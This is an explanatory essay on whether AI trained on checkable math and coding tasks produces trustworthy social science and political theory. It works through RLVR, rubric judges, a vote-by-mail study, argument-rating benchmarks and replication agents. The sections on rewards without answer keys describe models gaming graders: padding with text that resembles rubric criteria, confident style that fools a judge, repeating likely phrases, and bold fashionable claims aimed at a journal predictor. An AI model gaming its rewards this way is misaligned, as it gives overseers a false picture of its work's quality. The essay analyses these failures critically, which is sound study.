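# Can AI trained in verifiable domains produce trustworthy social science and political theory?

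## What makes a task checkable, and how much of social science and political theory is?

Large language models first learn to continue text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Since about 2024 their largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. Social scientists, including political scientists, economists and sociologists, study how people and institutions behave, and a computer can check only parts of their work. Political theorists ask what justice or legitimacy requires, and very few of their questions have an answer key. Political scientists already use these models for parts of their research, so it matters whether skill at work a computer can check carries over to work it can't.

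### How a model learns from marks

A task is verifiable if a fixed procedure can mark its answer right or wrong. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives two examples. In mathematics, the procedure may compare the answer with a stored solution, and in programming, it may run the code against a suite of tests. The stored solution is an example of ground truth, an accepted correct answer used to mark the work.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns such marks into training. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released family of models. The model receives a problem x and writes several attempts at it. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt y and compares it with the key:

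r(x, y) = 1 if the answer matches the key, and 0 otherwise.

The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts scoring above the average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. Suppose the model makes five attempts and gets two right. The average reward is 0.4, so each right attempt is 0.6 above the average and each wrong one is 0.4 below. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every attempt scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The usual formula also includes a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

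Checking answers this way takes little work. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a set-up with 30 training steps, each using 128 problems with five attempts at each. Neither a person nor a second model had to grade any of the 19,200 attempts.

Most requests to a model have no answer key, so developers have relied on human preferences instead. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score s. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))), so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. Developers then train the language model on these scores. *Tulu 3* presents RLVR as keeping the same training objective but replacing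 the reward model with a checking function. Unlike a match with the key, which measures correctness, a reward model's score predicts approval, and people may approve of an answer because it is fluent or agrees with them.

A newer method breaks quality into a written list of criteria (a rubric) and has another language model (an LLM judge) grade the output on each one. This extends training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends strongly on the quality of the grader.

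By late 2026, AI had advanced very far in checkable fields. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed. It also reports that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results the month before, most of them from a single prompt. In software, the evaluation group METR found that the length of task the best models can finish was doubling every four months (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

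### Checkability comes in degrees

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. A task may have some of these properties and lack others, so tasks don't divide neatly into those with an answer key and those without. In the essay's example, anyone can invent a diet in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years.

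Preparation can also make a task easier to check. A short numerical answer is easy to match against a key, whereas *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls a long proof in ordinary prose "less verifiable". Writing the same proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, makes it about as verifiable as anything can be. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Software could check everything except the first point. For that, experts in Lean and number theory had to judge whether the symbols mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Their judgement concerned one short definition that nobody disputed, but social science requires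 judgements of that kind at almost every stage.

### One policy, from the code to the question of fairness

Under universal voting by mail, the state mails a ballot to every registered voter, whether or not the voter has asked for one. In 2020, as US states looked for safe ways to vote in the pandemic, Donald Trump predicted that it would finish the Republicans, while a former Obama campaigner worried that it would hurt Democratic-leaning voters. Thompson, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Vote-by-Mail Has No Impact on Partisan Turnout or Vote Share*, used the fact that California, Utah and Washington had introduced the policy county by county. They compared the change in a county that switched with the change over the same elections in counties of the same state that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. Their equation is

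Y = β·VBM + γ + δ + ε,

where Y is an outcome such as turnout in one county at one election, and VBM is 1 if the county has switched and 0 if it hasn't. The term γ absorbs whatever is lastingly peculiar to the county, δ absorbs whatever happened across the state at that election, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of the policy. For turnout it came out at 0.021, or about two percentage points.

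A computer can show indisputably whether code runs, but that check is worth little alone because code with a mistake in it can still run. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, gives the example of a paper that specified a distribution with a variance of 2, while the software interpreted the 2 as a standard deviation.

Anyone with the archived data can check whether a published coefficient can be reproduced by comparing their result with the article's tables. Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, report that an AI agent reproduced the estimates exactly and that Straus, working separately, got the same ones. However, Straus counted 1,998 observations in the vote-share analysis, while the published article gives 1,881, probably because two statistical packages treat isolated data points differently.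 A match also shows only that the original authors reported their calculation faithfully, since a mistaken calculation can be reproduced too.

Extending the data past 2018 creates room for disagreement about which counties had switched to universal mail voting. Until then, a California county had universal mail voting only if it had joined a state programme under the Voter's Choice Act. In 2020 California guaranteed every voter a mailed ballot, and later made that permanent, so it is debatable whether a county that never joined the programme still counts as "not switched" in 2022. Straus and Hall tried both codings. In the model that allows most flexibly for county trends, the estimated gain in Democratic vote share is 0.4 percentage points if counties are coded by programme membership and 0.9 if they are coded by mailed ballots. The second coding also leaves no unswitched county in any of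 the three states to compare with after 2020. There is no answer key for choosing between the codings, and anyone who knows California election law can contest either.

The design isolates the cause only if the counties that switched would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, which nobody can observe. Thompson and colleagues probed this assumption by looking for "effects" in elections before a county switched, where no real effect should appear, and by re-estimating the equation with each county following its own trend, first a straight line and then a curve. The turnout estimate barely changed, going from 2.1 points to 2.2 and then 2.1. The Democratic vote-share estimate fell from 2.8 points to 1.1 and then 0.7, which suggests that the simplest version had mostly picked up a drift towards the Democrats that was happening anyway.

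They concluded that the policy has no meaningful partisan effect. That seems a fair reading, but the last estimate is still about twice its standard error of 0.3 points, so "no impact" is partly a judgment about how small an effect must be to not matter. A more cautious research summary from the University of Chicago leaves open a Democratic advantage in very close races. Other methodologists are the people who can dispute this step. Tests can make the assumption of parallel trends more or less believable to them, but can't confirm it.

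The natural way to check whether the result would hold in another state is replication, which means testing the claim again on new data. *The participatory and partisan impacts of mandatory vote-by-mail* (Barber and Holbein, 2020) used more than 40 million voting records and also found slightly higher turnout and no effect on who wins. But its data came from Washington and Utah, so the second team was studying much the same places as the first. A study of California, described in Caltech's *Universal Voting-By-Mail Increases Voter Turnout for Both Major Parties*, estimated that turnout rose by three to four points, and it also found no sign of a Democratic advantage. This agreement is encouraging, and it is new. The appendix to Thompson and colleagues lists 15 earlier studies of mail voting, and their estimates of the effect on turnout range from a large fall to a large rise.

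A sceptic in Georgia or Texas has several reasons to doubt that the original study's findings apply there. Oregon, Colorado and Hawaii provide little evidence either way, because each switched the whole state at once and left no counties for comparison. The states that adopted the policy also vote differently from the rest, by about 10 points in recent presidential elections. Finally, all the data in the original study predate the pandemic. *America's electorate is increasingly polarized along partisan lines about voting by mail*, published in September 2020, found that Democrats were much keener than Republicans to vote by mail that November, and that the gap had been widening since April.

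Thompson and colleagues state explicitly that their results are not evidence on whether the country should adopt the policy. It might cost too much or serve minority voters worse, and even if it did favour one party, there might be good reasons to adopt it. Facts still bear on whether the policy is a fair way to run elections. The newsletter Tangle reported that late-counted mail ballots pushed one candidate out of second place in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, and that some Republicans alleged fraud. Investigators can check that allegation, but they can't check how much weight a voting system should give to convenience relative to a quick result that losers will accept, which every voter has standing to dispute.

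### Why social science has so few answer keys

Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues argue in *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science* that much of the difficulty comes from concepts that nobody can observe directly and that researchers measure in competing ways. Socioeconomic status, for example, may mean a person's income, a family's income, or some combination of income, wealth, education and occupation. Each choice assumes a theory about what matters, so the field has no direct equivalent of an accuracy score.

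The best-known case in political science is the claim that democracies do not fight each other, often called the democratic peace. The political scientist Jack Levy thought it about as near to an empirical law as the study of international relations had come. Checking it requires a list of democracies and a list of wars, and somebody has to decide what belongs on each. The Correlates of War project, a standard dataset, requires 1,000 battle deaths before a conflict between states counts as a war. In 1999 India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Estimates of the dead lie around that threshold, and Pakistan had an elected government, which its army overthrew a few months later. Kargil refutes the claim only if the conflict counts as a war and Pakistan counts as a democracy, and reasonable scholars disagree about both.

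Cases are also few and arrive slowly, and more computing power can't produce more of them. The same dataset has fewer than a hundred wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and for much of that period there were few democracies that could have fought one another. Only five of California's 58 counties had switched to universal mail voting in time for the 2018 election, so the original study had evidence from only one election in those counties. By comparison, one small training run had 19,200 marks.

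Social science is also harder to check because people change their behaviour in response to theories about them, which is called reflexivity. Mathematical objects, such as the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, don't change in this way. Bill Clinton told Congress in 1994 that democracies don't attack each other, and gave this as a reason to promote democracy abroad. George W. Bush drew on the same idea in defending the war in Iraq. Once governments act on the theory, by building alliances among democracies or trying to create new ones, later peace and later wars are partly results of the theory and so are poor independent tests of it. Models of nuclear deterrence have the same problem, because the strategists whose behaviour they describe had studied the models.

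Reflexivity covers only the changes that social science itself causes. The partisan split over mail ballots in 2020 followed a pandemic and statements by party leaders, and could have happened without anyone reading political science. Old results go out of date as an answer key after either kind of change.

### Claims about what ought to be done

We can describe the evidence that would settle an empirical question, even if that evidence is hard to get. A normative claim, one about what ought to be done or what is just, may stay in dispute even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues point to scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One standard of fairness requires that, among people flagged as high-risk, the same proportion go on to reoffend in every group. Another requires equal error rates across groups, so that people who will not reoffend are equally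 likely to be wrongly flagged in every group, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to be missed. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards. A proof checker could confirm this mathematical conflict, but it could not determine which standard a court should adopt, because that depends on whose harms count for more.

Political theory is partly checkable. A reader can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether the factual premises are true, and whether the author uses "liberty" in the same sense throughout. Some of the field consists of theorems, such as Kenneth Arrow's result that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. These checks don't settle which premises to choose or how to weigh one value against another. New concepts, which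 some critics think language models cannot produce at all, are even harder to check because their worth becomes clear mainly through what other people manage to do with them.

Normative questions may still have right answers, and many philosophers think they do. But they are a problem for training because people who disagree about the answer also disagree about what procedure would reveal it, so these questions lack the first of the five properties.

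### What it would mean to trust the work

Trustworthy research is likely to be right, is open about its uncertainty, and can be checked by someone who did not produce it. A lucky guess may be right, but nobody has a way to check it. The AI agent that reproduced the mail-voting study got the coefficients right, but Straus and Hall fault it for keeping poor records of how it collected new data. For quantitative work, Rainey asks researchers to make reasonable decisions, carry them out, and document them so that others can confirm they did. Automatic checks can help a great deal with carrying out and documenting decisions. Rainey suspects, however, that current models are weak at justifying the assumptions behind a causal claim. In the mail-voting study, those assumptions were the part most open to dispute.

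In political theory, "likely to be right" can mean little more than that the reasoning is valid, the factual premises hold, and the argument stands up to the best objections from people who start with different values. Checking also works differently than in mathematics. The written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres observes that the checks establish the result without explaining it. Mathematicians can rely on such a proof before anyone understands it, but an argument for changing how a country votes has to persuade the people who will live under the change, and they can judge it only by following the reasons.

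## Does training on checkable tasks improve work that cannot be checked?

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. If training on mathematics and code transfers to social science and political theory, developers can keep training models on tasks that are easy to grade and expect the models' scholarship to improve too. If it doesn't, they have to reward good scholarship directly, with only substitutes for an answer key to grade it.

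### Why skill might carry over, and why it might not

Models trained with verifiable rewards usually reason at length before they answer. On a hard problem, a model may write out a plan, try a simple case, and go back to correct a mistake. Although the reward depends only on the final answer, training makes the whole of a successful attempt more likely, including any corrections along the way. If attempts with corrections succeed more often, the model learns to correct itself more often. Planning and self-correction are useful outside mathematics too, which is the main reason to expect transfer. A political scientist also has to keep track of assumptions over many steps, and a theorist has to notice when a conclusion goes further than its premises allow.

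Training on checkable tasks may not improve work that cannot be checked, because the algorithm rewards whatever gets past the checker. A faulty argument that reaches the right number earns the same reward as a sound one, and skills that the problems never require earn nothing. A competition problem is well posed, its premises are true by stipulation, and it has an answer, so a model gains nothing by asking whether the question makes sense or whether the evidence is too thin to settle it. Social scientists routinely have to ask both. Training on mathematics might even teach a model to always commit to an answer.

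### Mathematics training and chat training compared

Comparing finished models provides poor evidence on this question, because a model trained on mathematics and one trained on conversation usually differ in both their training prompts and how their developers rewarded them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied prompts and rewards separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. Their main test model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba that had learned only to continue text. Every run used the same optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and went through 5,000 prompts 15 times.

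The prompts came from three pools. The first contained competition mathematics. The second contained questions with reference answers, mostly in science and engineering, with smaller shares from business, economics and history. The third contained everyday chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and only 4.4% of these concerned mathematics or statistics.

The reward came either from an answer checker or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. For the multi-subject questions, the checker gave 1 for a match, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.5 for a response with no final answer to extract. Declining to answer therefore scored lower than answering wrongly, and a sceptic about transfer would worry about a model learning this.

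Yin and colleagues then tested each model on both checkable and open-ended work. The checkable tests were MATH500, which has 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. The open-ended test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions. A judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for response length.

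| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
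| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Transfer to checkable tasks was nearly complete. The mathematics pool contained almost no programming, yet training on it raised the programming score by 24 points. Chat training rewarded only approval, and most of its requests were not about mathematics. It raised the programming score by as much and also improved mathematics, coming within a point of mathematics training on MATH500.

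The results for conversation were very different. The model trained on mathematics with a checker scored 29.9, and the one trained on chat with a reward model scored 61.2. Replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points when the training prompts were mathematics problems, but 12.7 when they were multi-subject questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters when prompts leave room for responses to differ in more than the final answer, and competition problems leave little. More checkable material didn't close the gap either. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many multi-subject prompts, scored 30.3.

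Much of the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 probably came from the model learning to end its responses, though some may reflect reasoning skill carrying over into conversation. A model trained only to continue text often fails to stop. On a second conversation test, a quarter of the model's responses ran into the length limit before mathematics training, compared with 3% afterwards. The gain also came early. The model had reached 27.2 after five passes through the mathematics prompts, and ten more passes added less than three points. Mathematics training seems to add little to conversational ability once a model can already hold a conversation. The strongest evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to follow instructions. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1.

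On 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder competition, the untrained model was right 7.7% of the time and the mathematics-trained one 14.3%. With 32 attempts at each problem, the untrained model found the answer at least once for 33.3% of them, against 38.9% for the trained one. The untrained model could already find many of the solutions, and training made it find them more reliably. If that is generally how such training works, whether it helps with political theory depends on whether the model learned to argue well from its original training text and whether the reward happens to bring that ability out. Yin and colleagues also found that when they trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2.

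This result is only weak evidence about scholarship, in either direction. The main model has four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and an eight-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but frontier models are far larger. Yin and colleagues also switched off the extended "thinking" mode and limited responses in training to 3,072 tokens (word pieces), so they didn't test the long deliberation that the case for transfer mainly relies on.

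The conversation score is a weak guide too, because another language model assigns it. When Yin and colleagues replaced that judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the 61.2 fell to 21.9 and the 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, but the absolute scores depend on the judge as much as on the response. Chat training also came close to practising for the test, because a reward model predicts what people will prefer and the judge is meant to estimate nearly the same thing. Winning on AlpacaEval is no evidence that a model's arguments about justice are sound, and mathematics training could improve such arguments even if the model loses.

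### Frontier models on tasks that need judgment

The models that social scientists use have been through many kinds of training, so their performance can't be attributed to any one kind. It can still show how wide the gap between checkable and uncheckable work now is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's measurements to open-ended tasks and to tasks that take people much longer. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that needed judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

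The same account describes newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the finding that no design was useful, but only if a design can meet the bar without being useful or the two results cover different models. In either case, the newer models are better at designing tests than the earlier ones.

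In an evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset that makes it possible, up to a point, to score philosophical arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built it for questions that have no accessible ground truth or agreed method, but on which people can make progress by debating. One of their examples is what properties a voting rule should have, so these questions include much of political theory.

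The dataset contains ratings of arguments rather than conclusions. Philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the theory's defender has restricted it to finite cases. Each entry pairs a short position with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on its centrality (how much the position depends on the point being criticized), its strength (how well the criticism succeeds), its correctness and several other qualities, and then give an overall score.

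One entry defends approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like, partly on the ground that it frees them from voting strategically. The critique is that a voter who likes A slightly more than B and fears that B will win has a strategic reason not to approve B. Four raters disagreed about the strength of this critique, scoring it from 0.55 to 0.94, but roughly agreed on its overall worth, with marks from 0.27 to 0.35.

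In another entry, a model endorsed a mistaken critique. Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. The position in this entry is such a derivation: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to the critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness, and its fluent, step-by-step explanation made the same mistake as the critique, claiming that the premise contained hidden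 normative content.

Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a conclusion without thinking very much. They also found that the extended reasoning mode typically didn't improve a model's ratings. This is some evidence against transfer, because verifiable rewards have trained extended reasoning, and it ought to help here if it is a general skill. But the experiments date from September 2025, and even then a few worked examples in the prompt could get models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of the errors. Generally more capable models also rated arguments better, so some general ability does carry over. It is less clear whether the part that comes from reasoning practice on checkable tasks does.

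LMCA is an imperfect measure. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's score is the correlation between its overall marks and the average of the experts' marks, multiplied by 100. The best attainable score is about 85, because the experts don't fully agree. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most of them have no second rater, so "human performance" depends heavily on one careful person's judgement. Cooper and colleagues also warn that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and have a recognisable style, while those written by models are mostly weak. A model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes how LMCA's makers have since combined it with two other benchmarks, because much of the thinking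 they hope AI will help with lacks practical feedback from the world.

Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard expected of an employee. Newsroom America reports that, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's models do less well on tasks that its employees assign than on those in METR's original suite. But the employees' tasks are harder as well as less checkable, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to checkability.

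Kapoor and colleagues argue that this kind of gap matters for measuring how close AI is to automating AI research. Most tests of this use tasks on which success is easy to check. If performance on open-ended work lags further and further behind, those tests give a poor idea of what models can do outside them. They have begun running open-ended tests of their own, including one in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written.

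There is good evidence for a gap but much less that it is a "growing chasm," as they call it, mainly because checkable and uncheckable work are not measured on a common scale. METR can report that the length of checkable tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, but "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar" are grades, and nobody can say whether moving from one to the other in a year is faster or slower than three doublings. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain hard to establish. The gap could also seem to be growing simply because people notice the dramatic gains in mathematics and have no equally vivid measure of better judgment.

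### How developers build rewards without an answer key

If transfer is weak, developers can try to reward open-ended work directly. Several methods do this, each replacing the question "is this good?" with one that a computer can answer. The substitute may track quality quite closely. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training with a reward model that had no access to an answer key improved mathematical performance almost as much as training with the checker, perhaps because a model that predicts approval well also partly tracks correctness. But approval tends to match correctness in mathematics once people can see the solution, and it is a less reliable guide when people disagree about the conclusion.

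A judge that is an imperfect substitute for experts will, on average, overrate the essays it scores highly. Suppose its scores for a set of essays have a correlation of r with the experts' verdicts, and the relation is roughly linear. An essay that the judge scores z standard deviations above the average will then be, on average, only r × z standard deviations above it in the experts' view. For an essay two standard deviations up on the judge's scale, that is 1.7 if r = 0.85, but only 1 if r = 0.5. The difference is due to errors by the judge that happened to raise that essay's score.

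That calculation holds for a fixed set of essays, but training changes the set. It makes high-scoring essays more common, including those that scored well because of the judge's errors. After enough training, the essays may differ mainly in how much they benefit from those errors, and the correlation measured at the start no longer applies.

#### Marking against a rubric

Rubrics are the most direct substitute. A developer or another model writes the criteria and gives them weights w. If an LLM judge then gives a response marks g from 0 to 1, the reward is

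R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The algorithm then treats R like a mark from an answer checker. It optimizes the judge's assessment of whether a response meets the listed criteria. A model can improve that assessment by meeting the criteria, but also by adding text that resembles what they describe without meeting them, or by writing with a confidence that the judge mistakes for competence.

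A hypothetical essay on whether a state may compel its citizens to vote argues as follows. A government has authority only over people who have consented to it, and voting is a way of giving consent. Many people don't vote, so the government lacks authority over them. A law that fines non-voters would bring them to the polls and so give the government authority over everyone. The essay defines consent as voluntary agreement and discusses John Locke's idea that people can consent tacitly, for instance by using a country's roads. It adds that Australia fines non-voters and has turnout of around nine in ten. It answers the objection that compulsion restricts liberty by saying that voters may leave the ballot blank.

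The step introduced by "therefore" doesn't follow. The essay defines consent as voluntary, but the people the law brings to the polls come to avoid a fine, so their votes don't show voluntary agreement. The law would raise turnout without producing the consent that was supposed to justify it. Suppose a judge applies a rubric with five equally weighted criteria and marks every one correctly.

| Criterion | What the essay contains | Mark |
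|---|---|---|
| States a clear thesis | A defence of compulsory voting in the opening lines | 1 |
| Defines its main concept | Consent as voluntary agreement | 1 |
| Uses relevant thinkers and evidence | Locke on tacit consent, turnout in Australia | 1 |
| Answers a serious objection | The objection from liberty, with a reply | 1 |
| Reaches a conclusion that follows from the premises | An inference from forced voting to consent | 0 |

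The essay scores 0.8, even though the judge found that its central inference fails. Suppose the model's other attempt at the question was a short essay arguing that a forced vote can't supply consent, so consent can't justify compulsory voting. It has a thesis, a definition and a valid argument, but it scores 0.6 because it cites no one and considers no objections. The average score is 0.7, so training makes the flawed essay more likely and the sound one less likely.

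An obvious fix is to multiply the average of the other four marks by the fifth, the mark for validity, so that an essay with an invalid inference scores nothing. The flawed essay now scores 0 and the short, sound one 0.5. But both scores now depend on the judge getting the validity mark right, and that mark is the hardest to get right, as Opus 4's verdict on Aunt Dahlia showed. If the judge gets it wrong with probability e on either essay, the flawed essay scores e on average and the sound one scores 0.5 × (1 − e), so the flawed essay again scores higher once the judge errs more than a third of the time. Training also tends to raise e, because the invalid arguments that survive it are the ones whose flaws the judge misses.

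#### Predicting a reference answer

Writing a good rubric for every question takes work. A different method needs only one good answer to each question, say from a textbook or a published article. The model reads the question x and writes out some reasoning z. The developer then supplies the reference answer a and computes how probable the model finds its words, with the reasoning and without it. One version of the reward is

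R = p(a | x, z) − p(a | x),

where p is the average probability per word. Suppose the reference answer to the voting question is that a vote under threat of a fine isn't consent. If the average probability is 0.30 without the reasoning and 0.45 with it, the reasoning earns 0.15.

This method has an advantage over matching answers against a key because it can give partial credit and tolerates different wordings of a short answer. For example, reasoning that leads to "about two percentage points" can also make "a rise of roughly 0.02" more probable, even though the wording differs. The method seems reasonable for factual questions in social science that have short, settled answers.

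However, the method rewards reasoning for making one particular text more probable. Suppose another line of reasoning argues, with equal care, that fairness justifies compulsory voting even though consent does not, because everyone benefits from elections and so everyone should share the trouble of voting. That reasoning might lower the probability of the reference answer to 0.25 and earn −0.05 because it reaches a different conclusion. On a disputed question, whoever chooses the reference answer therefore also chooses which side to reward.

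The model can also raise its score by repeating likely phrases in its reasoning, which makes those phrases more probable whether or not the reasoning supports them. Long answers make this worse. If a 1,000-word essay depends on a ten-word inference, those ten words get 1% of the weight in the average. The other 990 are mostly phrasing, background and transitions, and a model can get better at predicting them without getting better at the inference.

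#### Learning to match expert writing

Developers can also train a model without a score by giving it good work to imitate. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make each next word of the example more probable. Yin and colleagues included two such runs for comparison, each with 5,000 examples. Both went badly. Imitating conversations lowered the small model's MATH500 score from 71.6 to 46.2 and its AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 2.6. Neither set of examples was expert scholarship, and better examples might have produced better results. But the results show that a model can copy the surface features of its examples and still get worse at the task.

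A more complex version adds a second model, the critic, and trains it to distinguish expert writing from the first model's. The first model receives a passage's question and writes its own answer. The critic estimates the probability D that an answer came from an expert, and the first model's reward is D. As the first model improves, the developer retrains the critic on its latest work. If the two kinds of writing became impossible to tell apart, a critic given equal numbers of each could do no better than assign D = 0.5 to every answer.

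In principle this could teach the model more than copying, because a critic that recognised bad arguments would force the model to stop making them. In practice the model only has to remove the differences that the critic detects, and the easiest to detect are usually stylistic, such as length, hedging and the density of references. LMCA contains the same shortcut, because its critiques also differ in style in ways that indicate which are likely to be strong. The essay on compulsory voting might already pass, because political theorists also define their terms, discuss Locke and answer objections, and some have published invalid arguments about consent.

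#### Training on where papers appeared

Academic fields leave a large record of judgments that nobody made to train AI. When a journal accepts a paper, its editors and usually several referees have read the paper and judged it worth publishing, and some journals are much more selective than others. Researchers have trained models on these records, which they call "institutional traces", in eight social sciences.

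In the basic procedure, a developer collects descriptions of published papers and labels each with the standing of its journal. A model then learns to predict the label from the description. The developer can use the predicted labels to rank new ideas or to reward a model that proposes them. Predicting the label is a verifiable task because anyone can look up where a paper appeared. The method treats journal placement as a measure of merit.

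Training a model on referees' decisions has some merit. Referees in a field know things that no short rubric contains, such as which questions other researchers would care about and which designs rarely convince anyone. They also often disagree, and a model that learns from thousands of their decisions can average out some of their individual quirks.

But editors may choose a paper partly for its surprising result, popular topic, or famous author, and an averaging model learns these shared preferences along with the shared knowledge. A model trained to score well with such a predictor can game it by attaching a fashionable question to a bold claim. It may also learn to avoid ideas the field has so far rejected, even though a good theory may predict badly at first.

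The predictor is weakest on details that a description omits. Two versions of the mail-voting study could have the same abstract even if California's counties are coded correctly in only one of them. A model that reads only the abstract must give both versions the same score.

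## Can AI agents reproduce and check published social science?

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and continues until a task is done. It can open a study's files and check details that an abstract can't show, such as whether a county is coded correctly. Social science could use this help because checking takes a lot of people. Hu, Zhang and colleagues note in *REPRO-BENCH* (2025) that one recent effort to reproduce 110 papers in economics and political science involved 347 social scientists.

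An agent can check a published study in four ways. It can rerun the study's original code on its data, or rebuild the analysis from the article and data without seeing the code. It can also judge whether the paper reproduces at all, which includes noticing when something is missing, or replicate the study on new data. Agents now rerun working code very reliably, but they are much less reliable at recognising when a result can't be reproduced, which a checker needs to do.

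### Rerunning the authors' code

Many journals require authors to deposit a replication package, which contains the data, the code and usually a note on how to run the code. Running a package can be difficult because the code may refer to a folder that existed only on the author's laptop, or depend on a software library that has since changed.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They ran the replication packages by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time. They also included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. They removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details, then asked the agents for specific results, such as a coefficient.

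Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers and Codex for 35.8%. Each paper has about four tasks, so if Claude Code's errors fell at random, it would have got about 76% (0.934⁴) of the papers entirely right, close to the actual 78.0%. The same calculation for Codex gives only 15%, well below the actual 35.8%, so its errors must have clustered in certain papers. When Codex couldn't get a package to run, it tended to fail every task from that paper. It gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks, often because of a missing library or a file path it couldn't repair. About a quarter of the answers it did give were wrong.

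Remembering published results from training probably explains little of Claude Code's score. It could correctly name the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of the papers, and it did no worse on papers published after its training data ended. But recognition seems to matter when the names are visible. Both agents scored 100% on the social science part of CORE-Bench, an older test that leaves the names in. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed them, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

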